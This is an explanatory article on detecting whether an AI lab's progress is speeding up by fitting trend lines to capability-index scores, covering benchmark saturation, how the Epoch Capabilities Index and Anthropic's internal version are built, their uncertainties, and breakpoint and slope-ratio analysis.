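# Measuring whether an AI lab is accelerating from the slope of a capability index

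## What it means for an AI lab to accelerate, and why an index is used to measure it

An AI lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, accelerates when its models improve faster than they used to. Whether a lab is accelerating has become a practical question because AI systems now do a large part of the work of building new ones. One way to find out is to use a capability index, which gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many different tests. If you plot the scores of one lab's models against their dates and fit a line, the slope is the lab's pace in points per year. If the line becomes steeper at some point, that suggests the lab has sped up.

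### Models, benchmarks and saturation

The models are mostly large language models, which labs train in two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of writing, much of it from the internet. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

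Researchers measure what a finished model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model the code of an open-source program and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the program's tests. Studies of long-run progress often keep only the frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same lab or, if the study covers the whole industry, from any lab.

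Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The practical maximum is often a little under 100%, since some questions are ambiguous or have no correct answer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from low single digits to saturation on SWE-bench in two years, and from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months on CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data.

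In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically too close to tell apart and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. For example, if two models score 90% and 92% on a test of 100 questions, they differ by two questions, but luck alone typically moves such a gap by about four. Akhtar and colleagues compared the best score with the fifth best on each of 60 language benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, the older ones more often. Keeping the test questions private did little to help. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most useful for AI research, which matter most here, are also getting harder to measure.

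### Level, rate and cause

People who argue about whether a lab is accelerating often conflate three claims: that its models are improving, that they are improving faster than before, and that AI is causing the speedup.

Suppose a lab's frontier models gain 10 index points a year in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The models are far better by the end, but the lab has not accelerated, because its rate of progress stayed the same. If they gain 20 points in 2026, the rate has doubled and the lab has accelerated. The index doesn't show why. The lab may have bought many more chips, hired well, copied a rival's good idea, or handed much of its research to AI. The acceleration would be AI-driven only in the last case, and even then AI might account for only part of it.

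A case from the spring of 2026 shows how hard the step from rate to cause can be. On Anthropic's own capability index, its model Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months of progress in two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, set out four possible explanations:

- The score was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
- Anthropic had raised its training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model) by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep doing.
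- Models had begun to pick up general skills for long, multi-step work, which would keep paying off.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress itself had sped up.

Todd thought the first two explanations were the most plausible. A single model above the trend is consistent with all four. Several more such models would make a fluke unlikely, but would not show whether AI was speeding up the research or models were learning a more general skill.

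When METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, it first asked whether capabilities there were growing faster than before, and then separately asked how much of the change was due to AI. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that improvement on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as a year before, and believed that help from AI explained much of this.

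Conversely, heavy use of AI does not prove that progress is faster, though some people take it as proof. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure shows how much of the coding Claude does, but it doesn't measure how fast the models improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that labs need more automation just to maintain the current pace. If each advance is harder to find than the one before, a lab may need ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore propose separate metrics for how far AI has taken over research and for how quickly AI is progressing.

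### The feedback loop, and why outsiders see it late

The cause of an acceleration matters because it helps predict whether the lab will keep speeding up. A lab that sped up by buying more chips will probably slow down again when the purchases level off, but one that sped up because AI improved its research may speed up further, since the research produces better AI.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this loop. As models get better and faster at AI research, they act as a larger research workforce. That workforce produces better models, which enlarge the workforce again. Advances in software can speed up research quickly because a lab can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The "intelligence explosion" of the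 title is the extreme case, in which progress that would have taken years happens in months or less.

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could keep the loop from gaining speed. Easy discoveries run out, so the same rate of progress takes more and more labor. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and a bigger workforce does not necessarily bring more of either. Some research tasks may resist automation and delay the rest. Some steps also take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more. The evidence on whether AI's growing contribution would outweigh these frictions is mixed and partly indirect, though Chan and colleagues think it leaves a coherent path to an explosion.

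The labs are pursuing the loop deliberately. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A lab can use a new model internally, including for its own research, well before anyone outside can test it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists more recent models that also appear to have been used internally before release, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So by the time a model's score appears on a public chart, the lab may already have spent months using it to help build its successor.

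The delay can also distort the slope of the public trend if it varies between models. A constant delay of six months would only shift the line by six months. But if a lab finishes two models twelve months apart and holds the first back for six months and the second for two, the releases fall eight months apart. On a chart of release dates, the lab then appears to progress one and a half times as fast as it does. A lab that held its later models back for longer would look slower than it is, which is the more worrying error for anyone hoping for early warning.

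In September 2026 Anthropic conceded that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three figures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures relate to the causes of progress and to safety, but none directly measures how fast the models improve. That still requires a measure of capability that stays valid over years.

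### Why one benchmark is too short and an index might not be

A single benchmark cannot show whether a lab is accelerating, because it distinguishes only between models that score in the middle of its range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, although GPT-2 was much better. Its later models o1 and o3 would both probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a far easier test. Successive models pass through a benchmark's middle range quickly, so even if underlying progress were perfectly steady, scores would stay flat, climb steeply and then flatten again. The climb would look like acceleration, and the second flat stretch would look as if progress had stopped.

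The remedy is to chain benchmarks together. No single test gives a good comparison between an old model that fails every hard test and a new one that gets full marks on every easy test. But a model from the years between may have scored somewhat better than the old one on an easy test and somewhat worse than the new one on a hard test, which makes it possible to place all three on one scale. Chess ratings similarly allow comparisons between players who have never met. Ho and colleagues use a statistical model that gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts the score from the gap between the two.

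The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, which adds many of Anthropic's own benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

Detecting acceleration was one of the index's original purposes. In simulations with artificial data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. This is encouraging, but the simulated acceleration began at a single moment, and a real one might build up gradually and be harder to detect.

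The index also simplifies by using one number to represent everything a model does, although labs specialize. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. An index made up largely of coding tests could therefore show Anthropic moving faster than a broader one would. Todd's best guess was that the AECI leans more toward coding and long, multi-step tasks than the ECI. This may be an advantage for catching the feedback loop early, because AI research draws on those skills, but it would make the index a poor basis for claims about AI progress in general.

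### Goodhart's law

An older worry applies to any number that people start to care about. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart gave a paper on monetary policy at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, when governments were adopting the idea of steering the economy by setting targets for the money supply. He suggested that a regular pattern in economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, the amount of money in some category might have tracked spending for years, but if a central bank restricts that category, banks and their customers have a reason to move their business into another one, and the old relationship breaks. Goodhart called his suggestion a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

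The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits and examinations in British universities. FORRT's glossary entry for researchers, *Goodhart's Law*, gives her wording as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Once everyone aims at good exam results, the results distinguish less well between students.

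Benchmarks have the same problem. A lab can tune a model to do well on particular tests without improving its general ability. This causes score inflation, in which scores rise by more than the ability they are supposed to measure. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of tuning for any one of them, but does not protect against a lab tuning for most of them.

Pressure on a capability index can also be downward. High scores help to sell a model, but fast progress can bring unwelcome scrutiny or count as evidence that a lab has passed one of its own safety limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) already treats it as plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had crossed its early warning threshold. A lab in that position might have reason to prefer an index that shows slower progress.

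Anyone who uses the slope of an index as evidence of acceleration must therefore answer three questions. How accurately can one measure the slope, and a change in it, from a few dozen models at most? What can one infer from a steeper slope about its cause, including AI's part in it? And how much could a lab change the slope, deliberately or not, without any matching change in what its models can do?

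## How many benchmark scores become one number

A trend slope comes from a line fitted to index scores, which are themselves estimates. Researchers can't observe a model's capability directly, so they infer it from an incomplete table of benchmark results. A capability index is the set of numbers that best accounts for those results.

Psychologists use item response theory to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time, based on who answered which questions correctly. Ho and colleagues applied nearly the same statistics to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

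### The formula

Suppose you already knew how capable a model was and how hard a benchmark was. A simple guess is that the score rises in proportion to capability, except that it stays at 0% while the benchmark is too hard and at 100% once it is too easy. Ho and colleagues expected the transitions to be gradual in practice, so they used an S-curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

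Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is its steepness. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Steepness determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. The curve is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can answer most. A benchmark that mixes easy and very hard questions has a shallow curve, so it separates models over a wider range of capability.

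The S-curve is a simplification because it runs from 0% to 100%, while random guessing on a four-option test earns about 25% and faulty questions can make a perfect score impossible. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%, and it fit the scores about as well. Two curves that fit equally well can still put different gaps between the models' capability scores, which can change the slope of the index.

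The capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses are all unknown and have to be estimated from the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a full table would contain. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, predicts the known scores, and then adjusts all the numbers together until the squared errors are as small as possible. A mild penalty on extreme values keeps the estimates from becoming too large or too small where there are few scores. The calculation takes a few seconds. It uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't force capabilities to rise steadily over time.

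Unlike the psychologists, Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately doubles the weight of its questions.

### A worked example

Three models and two math benchmarks from Epoch AI's public data show how the linking works. The benchmarks are GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of much harder competition problems.

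| | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B (2023) | 70% | no score |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | no score | 87% |

No benchmark has a score for all three models, and Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common. GPT-4o mini connects them.

To recover capabilities from scores, you invert the S-curve by converting each score $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A score of 70% becomes 0.85, 91% becomes 2.31, 7% becomes −2.59 and 87% becomes 1.90. When you compare two models on the same benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty cancels out, so the gap in log-odds equals the benchmark's steepness times the gap in capability.

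Four scores are too few to estimate the steepnesses as well, so assume both are 0.17 per index point, which is roughly what Epoch's published scores imply. Then:

- On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini is ahead of Llama 2-70B by (2.31 − 0.85) / 0.17, or about 8.6 points.
- On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4o mini by (1.90 + 2.59) / 0.17, or about 26.4 points.

GPT-5 is therefore about 35 points ahead of Llama 2-70B. Setting GPT-5 at 150 puts GPT-4o mini at 123.6 and Llama 2-70B at 115.0. Epoch AI, which uses many more benchmarks and estimates a separate steepness for each, puts GPT-4o mini at 126.1 and Llama 2-70B at 116.8. The same arithmetic gives a difficulty of about 110 for GSM8K and 139 for OTIS Mock AIME.

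The comparison is only as reliable as the linking model's scores. If GPT-4o mini had scored 5% on the harder test instead of 7%, its index score would drop by about two points, and Llama 2-70B's would drop too, even though Llama's own results hadn't changed. In the full table, many models usually connect any two benchmarks, so one odd score has less effect. It can still distort the comparison where few models connect two groups of benchmarks.

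Once a benchmark saturates, it has almost no influence on the capability estimates of new models. With the numbers in this example, GPT-5 should score 99.9% on GSM8K, and a model ten points better should score 99.98%, a difference of about one question in a thousand. Moving the estimate of GPT-5's capability by one point changes its expected score by 1.9 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME but by only 0.02 on GSM8K, so GSM8K would barely affect that estimate. An old benchmark can stay in the index, where it still helps to separate older models.

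A benchmark's difficulty is also uncertain when it is so new and hard that nearly every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. The estimate improves only once some models start to succeed.

### Why the scale needs anchors

The formula uses capability and difficulty only through the gap between them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would therefore leave all the predicted scores unchanged. So would doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving every steepness. Because these versions all fit the data equally well, someone has to choose a zero and a unit, much as the Celsius scale was set using the freezing and boiling points of water.

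Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its steepness to 1, which put the first version of GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public ECI, Epoch AI used two models instead, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Based on models that appear on both scales, one unit in the paper equals roughly 23 ECI points.

An ECI score therefore means nothing by itself, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch intends equal differences to be equally impressive, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Different anchors would shift or stretch the whole scale evenly, which could change the number of points a lab gains per year but not the ratio between two slopes. That ratio can change only if some parts of the scale are stretched more than others.

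The anchors fix the scores of only two models. Epoch refits the whole table when new results come in, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Comparisons should use scores from the same fit, because a small difference between an old download and a new one may come only from the refit.

### What goes into the ECI

One published version of the ECI used 1,123 scores, for 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, then adds older ones to extend the range of difficulty. Every benchmark has to produce a score between 0 and 1, which rules out leaderboards such as WebDev Arena, whose chess-style ratings have no maximum.

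A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI. Ho and colleagues used the same minimum and found that varying it barely changed most estimates, although a lower minimum let in more outliers with implausibly high or low capability estimates. Even with four results, a model's score depends almost entirely on one benchmark if the other three are saturated for it.

The results come from Epoch's own tests, independent leaderboards and the developers. Developers can choose to report only flattering results, so Epoch also includes its own tests and the leaderboards, which report scores whatever the outcome. Testing conditions vary too, and a score can depend on the wording of the prompt, how much computing power the model may use to answer, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Ho and colleagues left out systems built for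 one particular benchmark. When a model had results under several settings, they used the best one.

### How certain a score is

Researchers have put error bars on these scores in three ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

To draw the error bar for a model, Ho and colleagues moved that model's capability away from its best estimate until the overall error of the fit rose by 5%. The bar shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it does not correspond to any stated probability.

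Epoch has used the bootstrap, at least for its curves of expected scores on each benchmark. This method draws a new set of scores at random from the real ones, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and refits everything. After many repetitions, the confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

The intervals for individual models can be wide. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro has an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval covers about half a year of progress at the average pace Ho and colleagues found for frontier models. It also extends further above the estimate than below it. This is expected for a model near the top of the available tests, because high scores make it easier to rule out a weak model than a much stronger one.

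For the AECI, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This is a sensible check on whether a few benchmarks dominate a score. But any two subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the refits vary less than fits to new sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, intervals taken directly from such subsets are about half as wide as ordinary sampling error would justify. An index score is not a simple average, so the factor may differ, but the reported ranges are probably too narrow.

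None of the three methods can detect an error that affects the whole table. For example, if most of the benchmarks test coding, the index from every refit will mostly measure coding too.

### Whether one number is enough

Epoch compares the ECI to an IQ test, which also aims at a general ability behind many specific skills.

The method can be partly tested by checking how closely the formula reproduces the real scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. METR's tasks were not among the 38 benchmarks. A line fitted to about 60% of the models that had both measures explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon among the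 rest. When single benchmarks with enough data were used in place of the capability estimates, the median was 62%. So the index seems to capture something that extends beyond its own tests.

Individual models can still fit badly. In Epoch's data, Falcon-40B has an ECI of 104 and scored 25% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny model built for programming, has an ECI of only 85 but scored 35%. One number per model cannot account for both results. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that he needed two numbers per model to explain most of the variation in nearly the same data. The first was close to the index. The second captured a pattern of strong coding with weak vision and math, which he named "Claudiness" because Claude models typically had it.

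Across 179 models, from very weak to very strong, nearly all skills rise together, so one number explains much of the difference between models. Successive Claude models differ less, and more of that difference may come from changes in what Anthropic chose to train for. The evidence that one number is enough is therefore weaker for comparing successive models from a single lab, which is the comparison that the lab's trend slope depends on.

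### Anthropic's version

Anthropic introduced the AECI in April 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company used Epoch's implementation and added its own results. It fitted the internal and public benchmarks together in one table so that both would share a scale of difficulty. The table covered about 300 models, most from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic entered each configuration of a model separately, for example with and without step-by-step reasoning.

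A lab that runs hundreds of tests on every model can fill in far more of the table for its own models than an outsider could, and it can add hard tests as soon as the old ones saturate. Even so, Anthropic had too few hard benchmarks. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview to reveal much about how capable it was, so its score had large error bars.

The additions also make the AECI a different index from the ECI. Anthropic's own choice of tests largely determines what counts as capability. The fit does not correct for benchmarks that test nearly the same thing, so a skill that Anthropic measures in twenty ways counts for more than one it measures in two. Anthropic named its choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, and said that another reasonable choice could give more or less weight to the strengths of Mythos Preview. It used the benchmarks its staff already tracked. This guards against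 choosing tests after seeing the results, but a lab presumably tracks the skills it is trying hardest to improve.

Anthropic also reported that the two parts of the table have only a small number of models and evaluations in common. In the worked example, GPT-4o mini was the only connection, and a small error in one of its scores shifted every model on the other side of that connection. A few connecting models are better than one, but errors in their scores could still shift all the internal results relative to the public ones. This would most affect comparisons between Claude and other labs' models. It could also bend the Claude trend if older Claude models' scores depend mainly on public benchmarks and newer models' scores mainly on internal ones.

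Sharing anchors would not make AECI scores comparable with ECI scores, because two indexes can give Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 the same scores but give every other model different ones.

Epoch's index and Anthropic's AECI at first used different anchors. Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and an improved one that October. Epoch sets the June model at 130, which puts the October model at 133.6. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the first version of the AECI set the October model at 130 by mistake, and Anthropic corrected this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

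By Epoch's figures, if Anthropic also kept GPT-5 at 150, it stretched a gap of 16.4 points to 20, making every difference on the scale about 22% too large. If it only shifted the scale, every score was 3.6 points too low. Neither error would affect the slope ratio, but subtracting a score in the first card from a score in a later one would give the wrong gap.

### What an outsider can recompute

Anyone can check the public index, because Ho and colleagues published their code and Epoch publishes its data. A reader with a laptop can refit the index, drop the coding benchmarks, change the anchors or replace the S-curve, and see which scores move. Anthropic is right that its method can also be reproduced from public benchmark scores, but doing so produces a public index for Claude models, not the AECI.

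An outsider would need the scores on Anthropic's internal benchmarks to recompute the AECI. The Mythos Preview card shows the AECI as a plot, with a handful of benchmarks added for illustration, so the consultant had to extract the values from the picture. Those values are enough to fit a new trend line or try a different breakpoint, but not to find out how much of a model's score comes from coding, whether a few tests account for a jump, or how well the internal and public parts of the index fit together. Mythos Preview was particularly hard to check because Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, so most outsiders could not run their own tests.

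Working from plots has caused confusion. Before Epoch had released an official score for Mythos Preview, Todd reported that outsiders believed the model was on trend on the public index, whereas on Anthropic's index it showed six months of progress in about two months. A reader replied that both figures came from the same AECI data points. The results differed because people had processed the same measurement in two ways.

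Attempts to convert the scores into a more concrete measure have also produced different results. The consultant fitted a line between AECI scores and METR's time horizons, which matched earlier models almost perfectly, and used it to predict a time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, into doublings of the time horizon and arrived at 87 hours. METR could not easily have determined which estimate was closer, because its longest task at the time was 30 hours.

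Anthropic was still tracking the AECI in its system card for Claude Opus 5, so it still matters who can check it. One option is to give an independent evaluator access to the internal data, as Anthropic did when it gave METR extensive non-public data and a private version of its risk report. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

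## How a trend slope and a slope ratio are computed

To measure acceleration, you fit one line to the scores of models from before a breakpoint date and another to the scores of later models, then divide the second slope by the first. A slope ratio of 2 means that models gain points twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it. The difficult part is choosing which models to include, which date to give each one, where to put the breakpoint, and whether the two lines have to meet there.

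The usual choice is a line with one bend:

$$C(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

Here $t$ is the date in years and $\tau$ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before $\tau$, so the line rises $b$ points a year until then and $b + c$ points a year afterwards. The slope ratio is $(b+c)/b$. For a given breakpoint, ordinary least squares finds the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the scores.

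The two pieces of this line always meet at $\tau$, so if scores suddenly jump and then keep rising at the old pace, the formula can only represent the jump as a steeper slope.

### Which models, and which dates

A series for the whole industry and a series for one lab can have different slopes, because different labs hold the lead at different times. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) that had set a new record on the ECI by September 2026. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. If Anthropic had doubled its pace while it was behind, that would not have affected the industry series until a Claude model took the lead.

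A single lab's series shows the lab's own pace but includes few models. In Epoch's data, eight Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, scored higher than every earlier Claude model in that period. A line fitted to their scores rises 14.3 points a year. The scores scatter around the line by about 1.4 points, so the 95% range for the slope is roughly 12 to 17 points a year, even if you treat every score as exact. The choice of benchmarks adds more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues refitted their industry-wide index 100 times, each time on a random selection of benchmarks, and 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64 of their units a year, or about 10 to 15 ECI points.

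Studies usually keep only the frontier models because labs also release small, cheap ones, and a line fitted to all models would depend on how many of those a lab released. For the AECI, Anthropic also keeps only the best-scoring configuration of each model.

If only record-setting models are kept, a lab that stops improving adds no new points, and its fitted line keeps its old slope. Claude Fable 5 set the industry record on the ECI in June 2026, and no model in the data that Epoch AI downloaded on September 1 had beaten it. A series of record-setters does not reflect those months without a new record. A model can also set a record partly because its score came out slightly too high, and later models that are just as good are then excluded.

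Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways. The first used only record-setting models, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day, so periods without a new record appear flat. The fourth drew straight lines between consecutive records, because otherwise a lab can seem to progress faster just by splitting the same gain across more releases. The main conclusions were the same all four ways, which is reassuring about the industry's trend, but nobody has published the same check for the AECI.

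The date can be the day of release or the earlier day when a lab's staff could first use the model. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Using the same kind of date for every model matters most, and the Mythos Preview figures below show how large an error mixing the two can cause.

### Where the breakpoint goes

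You can choose the breakpoint in advance or estimate it from the data. Epoch AI estimated it from the 17 models that set a record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates, fitted the bent line for each, and kept the date with the smallest total error, April 8, 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85.

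A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has two more numbers to adjust, so Epoch compared them using two standard measures that penalize extra numbers. The odds in favor of the bent line were 13.5 to 1 on the first measure and 5.7 to 1 on the second, which has a larger penalty. When Epoch randomly resampled the frontier models, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on the first measure and 80% on the second. This is decent evidence that the trend changed, although Epoch did not test the bent line against a smooth curve that steepens throughout.

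The size of the change is much less certain. Even with four years of models from every lab, Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and its interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The ratio is less certain than either slope because errors in both affect it. A slightly lower slope before the break makes the ratio larger even if the slope after it stays the same.

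Epoch searched for a break only between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates, assuming there was none near either end. This is sensible for studying the past, because a line through the last one or two models can have almost any slope. But the search cannot find a very recent break, which is the kind an early warning system is meant to detect.

Anthropic, by contrast, wanted to know whether its newest model had departed from the trend, so it put the breakpoint at each of the three preceding models in turn and reported the range of slope ratios. This can detect a recent change, but it relies on the slope at the end of the series, where the estimate is least certain.

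### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true acceleration. In a typical setup, they created 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose at a steady rate. From a certain date, the models' true capabilities rose two, four or eight times as fast as before. Each model got scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and they discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. They then fitted the index and the bent line to the remaining scores, estimating the date of the break as part of the fit. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope ratio passed a threshold.

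The figure of two to three months to detect a doubling assumes moderate noise and an acceleration that affects every model. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

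The method also falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, on average, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the rate of progress has doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling. The probability of a true alarm is then 20%, and the probability of a false one is 38% of the remaining 80%, or about 30%. After an alarm, the chance that the rate has really doubled is therefore only about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation because of these false alarms.

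The simulated timing also doesn't apply to a single lab. At sixty models a year, about 15 come out in the three months after a break. The eight Claude frontier models came out over 20 months, or roughly one every three months, so an observer of Anthropic would typically have one new point in that time.

Ho and colleagues applied the method to real data and found a break in April 2024, with a ratio of 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold. Epoch AI's later figure of 1.85 is close, but it only weakly confirms the earlier result because the two analyses share most of their data. METR's time horizons provide somewhat better support because they use different tasks. Epoch found an acceleration of about 40% in those as well, with the break in October 2024.

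### A bend or a jump in 2024

Fitting a bent line assumes that the frontier changes pace without a sudden jump in level. Epoch AI relaxed this assumption in its April 2026 report, which compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index built from math benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

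The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another was a line that could bend once. A third used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope. The other five steepened smoothly. The most extreme of these was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

More flexible curves always fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, moved the date forward by one model, and repeated to the end of the data. On three of the four measures, the single straight line did clearly worse than curves that allowed acceleration, and the pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast.

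WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break. But the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and math, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

Several of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. With the lines, reasoning models improve at a constant rate, whereas the smooth curves keep getting steeper. Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

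Epoch AI later updated the two lines with data up to September 2026. The reasoning frontier rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models, a ratio of about 2.2. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the other models' pace.

This may explain why the bent line put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. A bent line cannot jump, so it has to start rising early to reach the higher level in time. Epoch's reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other line in February 2024, before any reasoning models had come out. A breakpoint in a continuous fit is therefore a poor guide to when something happened, and the events of April 2024 may not be what caused that year's acceleration.

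### Anthropic's readings in 2026

The same ambiguity arises for Anthropic with far fewer models. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave a slope ratio of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Almost all of the difference comes from the slope after the breakpoint, which is steeper when the same rise is fitted over a shorter period. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, that period contains one new model.

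Anthropic recomputed the ratio after removing groups of benchmarks and models, and found it relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was released. These checks help rule out some artifacts of the fit, but they can't show how later models will score, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the change would last.

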